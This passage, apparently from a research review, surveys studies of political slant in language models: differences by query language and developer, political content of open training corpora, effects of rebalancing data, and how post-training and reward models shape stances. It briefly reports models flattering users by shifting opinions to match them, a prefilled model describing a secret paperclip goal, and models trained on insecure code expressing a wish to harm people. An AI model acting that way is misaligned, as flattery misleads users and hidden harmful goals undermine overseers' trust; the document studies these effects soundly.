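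### Language compared with the developer's country

DeepSeek's results suggest that a model's developer, as well as the language of the question, can affect its answers. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the two influences by testing two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, on 30 issues related to China and 30 related to the United States. Each model answered 36,000 requests for texts such as letters, reports and novel plots, half in English and half in Chinese. Another language model then classified the stance of each text.

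The table shows the results for the China-related issues. Neutral texts and refusals make up the rest.

| Model | Supportive in English | Critical in English | Supportive in Chinese | Critical in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 33.4% | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 34.1% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% | 27.1% | 39.0% | 10.8% |

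All four models wrote more critical texts than supportive ones in English, but three of them, including GPT-4o-mini, wrote more supportive texts than critical ones in Chinese. Many texts were neutral in both languages, so a typical pair of English and Chinese texts would not contradict each other. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, for instance, GPT-4o-mini's texts were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese.

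On issues related to the United States, the two American models became slightly more supportive in Chinese. The two Chinese models became more critical, with the share of critical texts rising from about 19 to 30 percent. Their answers differed most between languages on issues that included American policy on Taiwan and American involvement in the South China Sea, both of which concern territorial disputes.

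Supporting an issue on these lists doesn't always mean supporting the country it relates to. One issue related to the United States is China and Russia strengthening their ties in opposition to it, and a text that supports this is hardly pro-American. The totals for each country therefore measure political loyalty less accurately than the results for individual issues.

To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between sets of answers. If p and q are the shares of each stance in the two sets, and m is their average, this is

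½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The measure is zero when both sets contain the same mixture of stances and increases as the mixtures differ. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language had a somewhat larger effect overall, and it mattered most on China-related issues such as Xi's governance, technological self-reliance and the response to COVID-19. The developer's country mattered more than language on several American issues, including economic policy and influence in Latin America. On most issues, the two effects were similar.

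American and Chinese companies may use different pretraining data as well as different post-training, so an effect of the developer's country could come from either or both. Lim and Röttger could not separate these influences.

### Could something else explain the difference?

Chinese text might be more favourable to China than English text even without state control, since people often write more warmly about their own country. The experiment with Llama 2 partly supports this, because ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news from the same press on broadly similar topics, so language alone does not explain the results.

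The experiment can't show what Chinese writers would say without state control. Censorship affects ordinary web pages too, so removing scripted passages from a corpus doesn't make the rest independent of the government. Whether or not state control explains why the Chinese text is favourable, the model's answers reflect an imbalance in the text it learned from.

Translation could also distort the comparison. A translator might soften criticism, or a judge might prefer whichever answer reads more naturally. Waight and colleagues reduced this risk by having people or models judge each pair in both languages, so that each answer was sometimes the original and sometimes the translation. An error that made all Chinese answers sound warmer should also have affected questions about other countries, but the human judges showed almost no overall preference on those. The questions are harder to check,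 because a word for "autocracy" or "democracy" may have different associations in each language even if the translation is correct.

Developers may also train models to behave differently in different languages, for example by rewarding neutral answers about politics more often in English. This can't explain the Llama 2 result, because every copy received the same instructions. When the researchers translated those instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect, so later training can reduce a slant from pretraining. Several companies are also unlikely to have deliberately given their models different attitudes in Vietnamese, Turkish and Danish that happened to follow each country's press freedom.

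A model may also infer the user's views from the language of the question. It might answer a question in Chinese as if the user supports the Chinese government, just as it might defer to a landlord about rent control. The commercial audits cannot rule this out, but the Llama 2 experiment shows that adding text can produce the difference without any training to please users. The added text also had a strong effect in traditional Chinese, which is mainly used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, where a model that matched its readers' views would be less likely to praise Beijing.

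The experiment is therefore good evidence that an imbalance in Chinese training text can make a model's answers differ between languages. The evidence that it does so in commercial models is indirect, because nobody outside the companies has compared versions of those models trained with and without state-coordinated text.

### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces much of the text on a subject, phrases it consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mainly in one country. To test the idea outside politics and state media, they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus at what age children should receive particular vaccines. Countries recommend different ages, and health authorities publish their schedules in their national languages. The test covered 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries and 56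 languages.

Changing the answer with the language can be useful here, because a parent who asks in Korean probably lives in South Korea and needs that country's schedule.

The models mostly gave the American schedule, whatever the language. For doses on which both the United States and the other country had a recommendation, they did so from 64.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Opus to 77.8 percent for GPT-4. Some of those answers were correct, because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even when the country's official recommendation was different, the models gave the American one between 50.8 and 68.8 percent of the time. English-language text may have shaped their answers in other languages, which would fit the idea that models use English as an intermediate step.

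The national language still made some difference. The researchers estimated how often each model gave the correct local age for the 487 doses where the official age differed from the American one. For GPT-4o, the estimate roughly doubled, from 8 percent in countries that are home to 60 percent of their language's speakers to 16.8 percent in countries that are home to 98 percent, but most of its answers were still wrong.

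## How closely political stances follow the training data

In the Llama 2 experiment, adding one-sided text changed the model's answers. It did not show whether ordinary training corpora favour one political side or, if they do, whether models trained on them lean the same way. A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can measure the political leaning of both the data and the resulting models.

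### Left- and right-leaning documents in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three models whose published corpora don't overlap, OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group includes both recipes and even-handed articles about elections.

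| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all four corpora, though about 95 percent of documents are neutral. Whether this makes left-leaning views over-represented depends on the baseline.

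The labels contain errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher than those in the table. It also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles, and mistakes of this kind could push the ratios either way. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only 5 to 6 percent of them got a political label. But if the classifier mislabelled 1 percent of the neutral pages, those mistakes would make up a sixth to a fifth of the documents it called political.

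The classifier's instructions also define the two sides in American terms. They list "death tax" as right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the ordinary name of the tax.

As a check, the researchers counted documents from 94 popular American news sites. Sites that publish more left-leaning than right-leaning articles supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matching documents. However, 74 of the 94 sites, or 79 percent, fall into that group, so the corpora would show nearly the same imbalance if every site had supplied the same number of documents.

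### Measuring stances in the text and in the models

The researchers next measured support for eight policies. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether a document supported or opposed each one. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1, when every document with a stance opposes the policy, to 1, when every one supports it. The table gives the counts for RefinedWeb, with scores calculated from them and from the equivalent counts for the Pile.

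| Policy | Support in RefinedWeb | Oppose in RefinedWeb | RefinedWeb score | Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances and trade) | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
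| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

These labels are imperfect too. On 200 documents labelled by two people, the model's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 78 percent, ranging from 69 percent for law and order to 86 percent for migration. Language models can also be politically biased when they label text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that naming the party behind a statement changed how models rated it, even when the party was close to the centre.

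To score the models, the researchers reused the 239 voting-advice statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They put each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers every time, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score on a policy is

(1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ rⱼ

Here n is the number of statements about the policy that the model answered, and rⱼ is its response to statement j, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with statement j means supporting the policy, and −1 if agreeing means opposing the policy. For instance, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for social welfare.

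The models mostly favoured the same policies as their corpora. The correlation between the two sets of eight scores was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The average correlation across all seven pairs of model and training dataset was 0.88.

### What the correlation can bear

Five of those seven pairings involve stages of a single model, OLMo 3. Three of those five use post-training data, which leans further left than the pretraining corpora. The four pairings with pretraining data average 0.84.

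Each correlation is also based on only eight data points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia, so Pythia's result is compatible with no relationship. Pythia's many unusable answers may explain its weak result, but that still leaves clear evidence of a match for only two independent models.

The choice of policies makes a high correlation easy to get. Of the eight policies, the four that the left tends to support have positive scores in every corpus, and the four that the right tends to support have negative scores. A model that took the left-leaning side of every issue with equal strength would reflect none of the differences between issues in its corpus, yet its scores would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon 2's actual 0.88. The correlation therefore shows that the text and the model lean the same way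 overall, but it is weak evidence that a model follows its corpus issue by issue.

Nor does it show that a model learned its stances from its own corpus. The stance scores of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates with its own corpus at r₁, and that corpus correlates with another at r₂, the model's correlation with the other corpus can't be lower than

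r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The political stances of OLMo 3's base model correlate with those in Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3's correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.956. The model's stances must therefore correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.76 or more, although its developers never used that corpus. Distinguishing between the corpora would require one with a clearly different political leaning, such as the state-scripted Chinese text.

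Finally, a correlation is not affected by scale. If a model's scores were exactly twice its corpus's, the correlation would be 1, even though the model was far more one-sided than the text. So the result doesn't test the prediction that a base model reproduces the shares of opinion in its corpus. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change a model's stances in proportion.

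### Training text or public opinion

If corpora resemble each other, researchers can at least ask whether models resemble web text more than they resemble the public. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. At least 1,500 Americans had given their view on each case in an existing survey. For example, 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic.

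The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each. They then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human reader's (rank correlation 0.68).

Two versions of OLMo were the only models in the study trained on exactly one of these corpora. Their stances correlated with those in that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between cases. Both models matched the corpus significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. Because this result is based on 32 cases, it is stronger evidence than the result based on eight policies.

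GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched three of the corpora better than it matched any group of respondents. Similar leanings across large collections of web text could explain this. The result supports the idea that models reflect the people who write online more than they reflect the general population, but a match with a particular corpus doesn't show that a model trained on it.

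Some models did not fit the pattern. BLOOMZ, which is multilingual, showed no significant correlation with those three corpora, and T0 correlated only with the public. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference could be due to chance. Its results should also be read with extra caution because the same model had rated the documents.

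### Why a score near zero is ambiguous

A corpus scores zero on a policy when equal numbers of documents support and oppose it. Nobody has to contradict themselves for that to happen, since different people wrote them. A model's zero is an average over thousands of its own answers, and it can come about in several ways:

| Answers on housing policy that average to zero | Does the model contradict itself? |
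|---|---|
| Every wording of "cities should cap rents" gets half agreement and half disagreement | Yes, at random |
| Half the wordings always get agreement and the other half always get disagreement | Yes, depending on the wording |
| The model always supports rent caps and always opposes building more public housing | No, it has a mixed view of the policy |
| The model agrees with every statement, including "cities should not cap rents" | Yes, but it may be ignoring the "not" |

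For a single statement, the score limits how often the model can contradict itself. If every answer is either agreement or disagreement, a score of s means that (1 + s)/2 of the answers agree with the statement. Two answers picked at random then conflict with probability (1 − s²)/2. This probability is 18 percent at a score of 0.8 and 48 percent at 0.2, almost as high as the 50 percent at zero.

Contradictions are most likely on issues where the average score is near zero, but the average can't show whether a model contradicts itself or what triggers the change. Finding out requires separating the answers by statement and wording. A high correlation between the model's scores and the corpus's mostly reflects default slants, and the model could still reverse itself many times on issues where both scores are small.

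Training can move answers towards this ambiguous middle without moving them left or right. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model, called coastal and southern, that were fine-tuned on sports team preferences. The original model put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single rating for eight of nine political questions. Both copies spread their probability more widely across the ratings, with no clear shift to either side. Nine questions are too few for firm conclusions, but average leanings alone might not have shown this change.

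### What happens when researchers change the text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. The six collections were about the same size. The researchers removed hateful posts, then gave the models the Political Compass Test, whose scales run from −10 to 10.

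Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved it from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. In later research, just paraphrasing the test moved other models' economic scores at least as much.

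The effect extended beyond the questionnaire. When the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning outlets, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. More partisan text and longer training did not push the scores to the extremes. A model evidently keeps some of what it learned in its original pretraining even after further training on one-sided text.

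Text can also convey an outlook without stating it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained copies of ten post-trained models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data for each copy was about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief.

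The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief, and asked about things the training text didn't cover, such as how a person explains events or copes with them. Before training, the models chose a given belief's reply 16.7 percent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, they chose the reply that matched their training 31 to 41 percent of the time. Training also affected factual questions that both copies of a model could answer. The copy trained on the belief that one is incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the copy trained on the opposite belief.

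The size of the effect depended on how the text presented the reactions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matching choices rose by 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 points when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 points when they were examples on a worksheet. Ordinary pretraining text is more like the two conditions with smaller effects, because it consists mostly of other people's words.

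These beliefs concern the self, and no one has run the same test with politics. But if the same holds for political outlooks, counting documents that argue for or against a policy would miss part of what a model learns. A tenant's complaint about a broken boiler and a landlord's complaint about unpaid rent take no position on rent control, and a classifier would probably label both neutral. A model might still learn from thousands of such complaints how tenants and landlords see the world.

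### Would rebalancing the corpus help?

In principle, a developer could equalize the numbers of left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 by deleting 44 percent of those labelled left-leaning. These deletions would remove only 1.7 percent of the corpus. The evidence from Feng's team and from Llama 2 suggests that such changes would move a model's default answers in the expected direction.

Equal totals of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not balance the individual issues, however. Suppose the developer of RefinedWeb counts every right-leaning document 2.27 times to match the left, and that supporters of free markets and of stricter migration policy all write right-leaning documents. Support for free markets would rise from 26 to 44 percent of the documents that take a stance on that policy, which is still a minority. Support for restricting migration would rise from 46 to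 65 percent, a clear majority. To balance each issue, the developer would have to find and weight the relevant text for every dispute, including disputes nobody has thought to list.

Rebalancing the training data could also make contradictions more common. A model that is evenly split on rent control gives conflicting answers more often than one that supports it 70 percent of the time. Because the rebalanced model no longer favors either side, a slight cue could change its answer.

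Balancing the viewpoints in the training data overall doesn't prevent reversals triggered by context, because these depend on where each viewpoint appears. If Turkish text takes one side of the Aegean dispute and Greek text takes the other, adding more of both leaves the pattern intact. To change it, the developer would have to add Turkish text that takes the Greek side. The model would then misrepresent what people writing in Turkish usually say, and would be worse at predicting their text.

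Training a model on answers that researchers consider balanced can still shift its political stances. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers. Training on the partisan answers shifted the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on the balanced answers shifted them to the right of the original GPT-4.1's. This may be because the original model leaned left, so text in the middle pulled it rightwards.

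In the same study, the researchers diluted the partisan text with an equal amount of general assistant data. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten subject areas tested, while the right-leaning copy differed in only two. Wu and colleagues found that replacing some of the training replies with ones from a rival belief weakened the original belief more than replacing them with neutral replies. Adding opposing text may therefore weaken a stance more than adding neutral text, but both studies trained finished assistants on a few hundred examples, so the result may not hold for pretraining.

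Choosing what to remove is also a political decision. Feng and colleagues warn that filtering text to reduce bias risks censorship and could exclude some people from political debate. The classifier's errors would add to the problem, because a filter that misses many more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones would treat the two sides differently while appearing to apply the same rule to both.

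### Equal shares are not neutral

Rebalancing also assumes that half left and half right is the correct mixture. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are a position too. They add that balancing viewpoints may bring in less reliable text if the quality of information differs between them. A model misleads its users about two claims if it presents them as equal when the evidence favours one. The researchers still think developers should aim for partial neutrality, because it respects people's ability to make up their own minds.

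Ceron and colleagues do not recommend giving every opinion an equal share of the training data either, because that would include defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their corpora contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its sources. This would give people who disagree, such as a tenants' group and an economist, the same figures to argue about, though it wouldn't remove a slant.

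One alternative is to judge neutrality by a model's answers instead of its training text. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides while keeping the two levels equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 disputed issues that were all more about values than facts.

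The best answers by this standard usually gave each side a short paragraph. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average. Participants approved of them almost as much as answers that took their own side, with approval less than 10 percent lower on average. Most models' default answers got more approval from the liberal side, but Grok's did not.

The researchers got the two-sided answers from GPT-5.4 by asking for them, without changing its corpus. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) also leave the corpus unchanged. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they train a finished model to treat matching requests from opposing sides alike. Neither approach requires anyone to decide how many documents each side should have, but both depend on the model having learned each side's arguments well enough to present them.

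## What training after pretraining changes

Most people use assistants, which are base models that developers have trained further on a much smaller set of conversations. This later training can strengthen, hide or reverse a stance the model learned in pretraining. It can also create contradictions that don't come from the pretraining data.

### From many voices to one assistant

Marks and colleagues explain that a base model can already act as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a transcript of an assistant helping a series of users, followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. One early version put 14 sample conversations before the question. The samples cue the model to write as a certain type of speaker, but only while they remain in the context.

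Training on example answers makes the effect last. The developer collects conversations with good replies, and the model learns to predict those replies with the same loss as in pretraining. Nearly all the replies sound like the same helpful, well-informed character, so the model learns to predict that character's words whenever the text is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant.

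The next stage uses judgements about which of two replies is better. In one common method, the developer first trains a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, r. The scores predict how often people would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If a reply supporting rent control scores 2 and one opposing it scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the supporting reply 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

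Pretraining penalises a model for departing from the split of opinion in its corpus, but this stage has no such penalty. Developers do usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. If β stands for the strictness of that limit, and only two answers are possible, the best result the model can reach is

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the model supports rent control 70 percent of the time before this stage, and β is 0.5. If the supporting reply scores one point higher than the opposing one, the odds of support are multiplied by 7.4, and support rises to 95 percent. A moderate preference among raters therefore nearly eliminates the minority answer. If the two replies score the same, support stays at 70 percent.

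### Why other voices can still surface

The training examples are mostly dialogues, so they do little to remove what the model has learned about how landlords write newsletters. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which tools for identifying concepts inside a base model also worked on its post-trained version. Researchers in another study found patterns of activity that appeared when the model processed text about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. Strengthening those patterns made the assistant behave like those people.

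Other characters are easiest to see when a prompt departs from the usual dialogue, in which users write only their own side. Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal, so the model probably learned it from such stories.

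Traces of human writers can appear in ordinary conversations too. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

Neither example involves a political opinion, but a request for a blog post or a vlog script also departs from the usual dialogue. That may be why such requests changed models' choices in the writing-task experiments.

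Training on example answers can also change the assistant's character in ways the developer did not intend. Models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks have later expressed a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give the replies in the training data. The same reasoning could explain why training GPT-4.1 on partisan answers about economics changed its answers about criminal justice.

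### Six assistants and the same questions

In June 2026, the Washington Post found large differences between assistants from companies that train largely on web text. If the corpus alone determined an assistant's stance, these assistants should be similar.

The newspaper asked six models the same political questions, which researchers had designed. Each model had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation switched off. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The percentages below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

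| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differ by only one left-only answer, but ChatGPT gave 24 such answers and Gemini gave two, a gap far too large to be chance.

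Polarization Research Lab's earlier *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) also found that Gemini was the most balanced and OpenAI's models the most slanted. In that study, 10,007 Americans judged anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 issues. The difference between the two companies therefore doesn't depend on one reporter's judgement or one version of each model.

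The companies don't publish their corpora, so different pretraining data could explain part of the gap. It seems less likely to explain Grok's answer on transgender rights. The Decoder notes that the answer gave only right-leaning arguments and matched the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, while many of Grok's other answers leaned left. This suggests deliberate intervention on particular topics, though the evidence is circumstantial.

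### What a count of arguments leaves out

The Post's test recorded which arguments a model presented, and a model can present an argument without favouring it. Only Gemini's answers included a reason for the United States to conquer new territory by force, which was that it could strengthen the economy. This is better evidence that Gemini tends to present both sides than that it supports conquest. If forced to choose a side, Gemini might show a firm preference that its balanced answers conceal, or it might show no preference.

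The word limit could also have made some answers look more partisan. Thirty words leave room for about two short sentences, so a model that would normally mention the opposing case may have dropped it. According to The Decoder, some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus. On those questions, a one-sided answer might be the accurate one.

Most of the one-sided answers favored the left. Assuming there were 30 questions, these included both of Gemini's one-sided answers, all 13 of Claude's, 24 of ChatGPT's 25, 21 of DeepSeek's 23 and 15 of Arya's 16. Only Grok's were divided fairly evenly, with 12 for the left and 10 for the right. Apart from Grok, the models differed much more in how often they took a side than in which side they took.

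Which way Grok leans politically seems to depend on the questions. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mainly leaned right.

### What the base model already contained

Models from different companies could lean the same way because of pretraining, or because post-training pushes them all in that direction. To separate the two, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages of training. Ceron and colleagues studied three models, but they had both the intermediate versions and the post-training data only for OLMo 3.

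In the study, OLMo 3's stance on each of the eight policies kept the same direction at every stage of training. For example, the base model already tended to support social welfare and environmental protection and to oppose free-market policies. Later versions differed in how strongly they took these positions.

The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data but is more lopsided. On average, 5.4 percent of the documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right, compared with 2.46 percent in the two post-training datasets.

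| OLMo 3 dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (most of pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference judgements | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The ratios are higher mainly because right-leaning text is scarcer. From Dolma 3 to the example answers, the share of left-leaning documents falls by about two fifths, while the share of right-leaning documents falls by about five sixths. The stance in the example answers is significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and the stance in the preference data is significantly stronger on three.

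The model already matched its data closely before this stage. The correlation was 0.91 for the last part of pretraining and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. This is evidence that post-training did not create OLMo 3's political leaning from nothing.

It is weaker evidence about how much post-training strengthened that leaning. Base models follow instructions poorly, so a base model may score near zero because many of its answers are muddled. OLMo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two policies. Some of the later increase may therefore come from clearer answers rather than firmer positions.

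The researchers also did not train OLMo 3 on right-leaning conversations to see whether its direction would reverse. The experiment with partisan economics answers suggests that it could, since a few hundred examples moved GPT-4.1 in either direction. Many assistants may keep the leaning from pretraining because their later training doesn't counter it strongly enough.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

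Reward models influence which stances survive the preference stage, and the stances they favor can be surprising. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The surveys record the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and party.

Yang had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages. If a model's percentages matched a group's exactly, it scored 1 for that question. For answers on a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the score is

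1 − W/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the answers would have to move to make the two sets match. If there are four options and 30 percent of the answers would have to move one step, W is 0.3 and the score is 0.9.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

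That doesn't fit the simple story that preference training makes assistants sound like liberal graduates. However, a reward model that scores every option similarly will look closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, even if it doesn't favour their views, and far from groups that mostly agree. Yang's ranking could partly reflect this. The test also used short survey answers, while reward models normally compare full replies, whose tone and detail affect the score.

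### How post-training can create contradictions

Post-training can widen a difference in the opinions a model expresses in two languages if it covers only one of them. Suppose a base model supports rent control 70 percent of the time in English and 40 percent of the time in Turkish. The developer collects preference judgements only in English, where replies supporting rent control score one point higher than replies opposing it. With β at 0.5, support in English rises to 95 percent. If none of this training carries over to Turkish, support there stays at 40 percent, and the gap grows from 30 to 55 points.

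Real training carries over between languages to some extent, and most companies don't disclose which languages their preference data is in. The Llama 2 experiment gives some reason to think language coverage matters, because the scripted Chinese news had less effect when the researchers translated the later instructions into Chinese.

Training after pretraining can also cover topics unevenly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has used to train its models since early 2024. One describes Claude as generally happy to offer opinions, but not on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice. This supports Triedman and Shmatikov's suspicion that Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4 to avoid taking sides on gun control.

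Rent control isn't among the examples. A model trained this way might recommend a rent cap when a tenant asks about housing, but decline to take a side when she asks about a political party's promise to introduce one. The two replies would contradict each other only if the model also said in the second that it never takes sides on rent policy.

Sycophancy can make a model reverse its opinion from one user to another. Suppose the people judging replies prefer agreement with the user, so that support for the cap scores one point higher when the user is a tenant and one point lower when the user is a landlord. With β again at 0.5, a model that started at 70 percent support would support the cap 95 percent of the time for the tenant and 24 percent for the landlord. This could happen even if the corpus contained no link between owning property and opposing rent control.

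### What developers report

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes evidence of this kind of mirroring. The company wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded models' answers for five kinds of bias, from 0 for none to 1 for the most:

- dismissing the user's view
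- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions, more on charged questions, and the most on charged liberal ones. When they were biased, they usually stated a personal opinion, covered only one side of an issue or amplified the user's stance. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, which scored up to 0.138.

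OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 10 percent of the political ones.

The Post's later result for GPT-5.5 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI itself counts one-sided coverage as a kind of bias. The word limit may explain part of the difference, and GPT-5.5 is newer than the models OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the aim of keeping ChatGPT objective by default but gives no new scores.

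Anthropic measures even-handedness with paired requests, such as one to argue for a party's health policy and one to argue for its opponent's. A model scores well if it answers both with similar depth, effort and evidence. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

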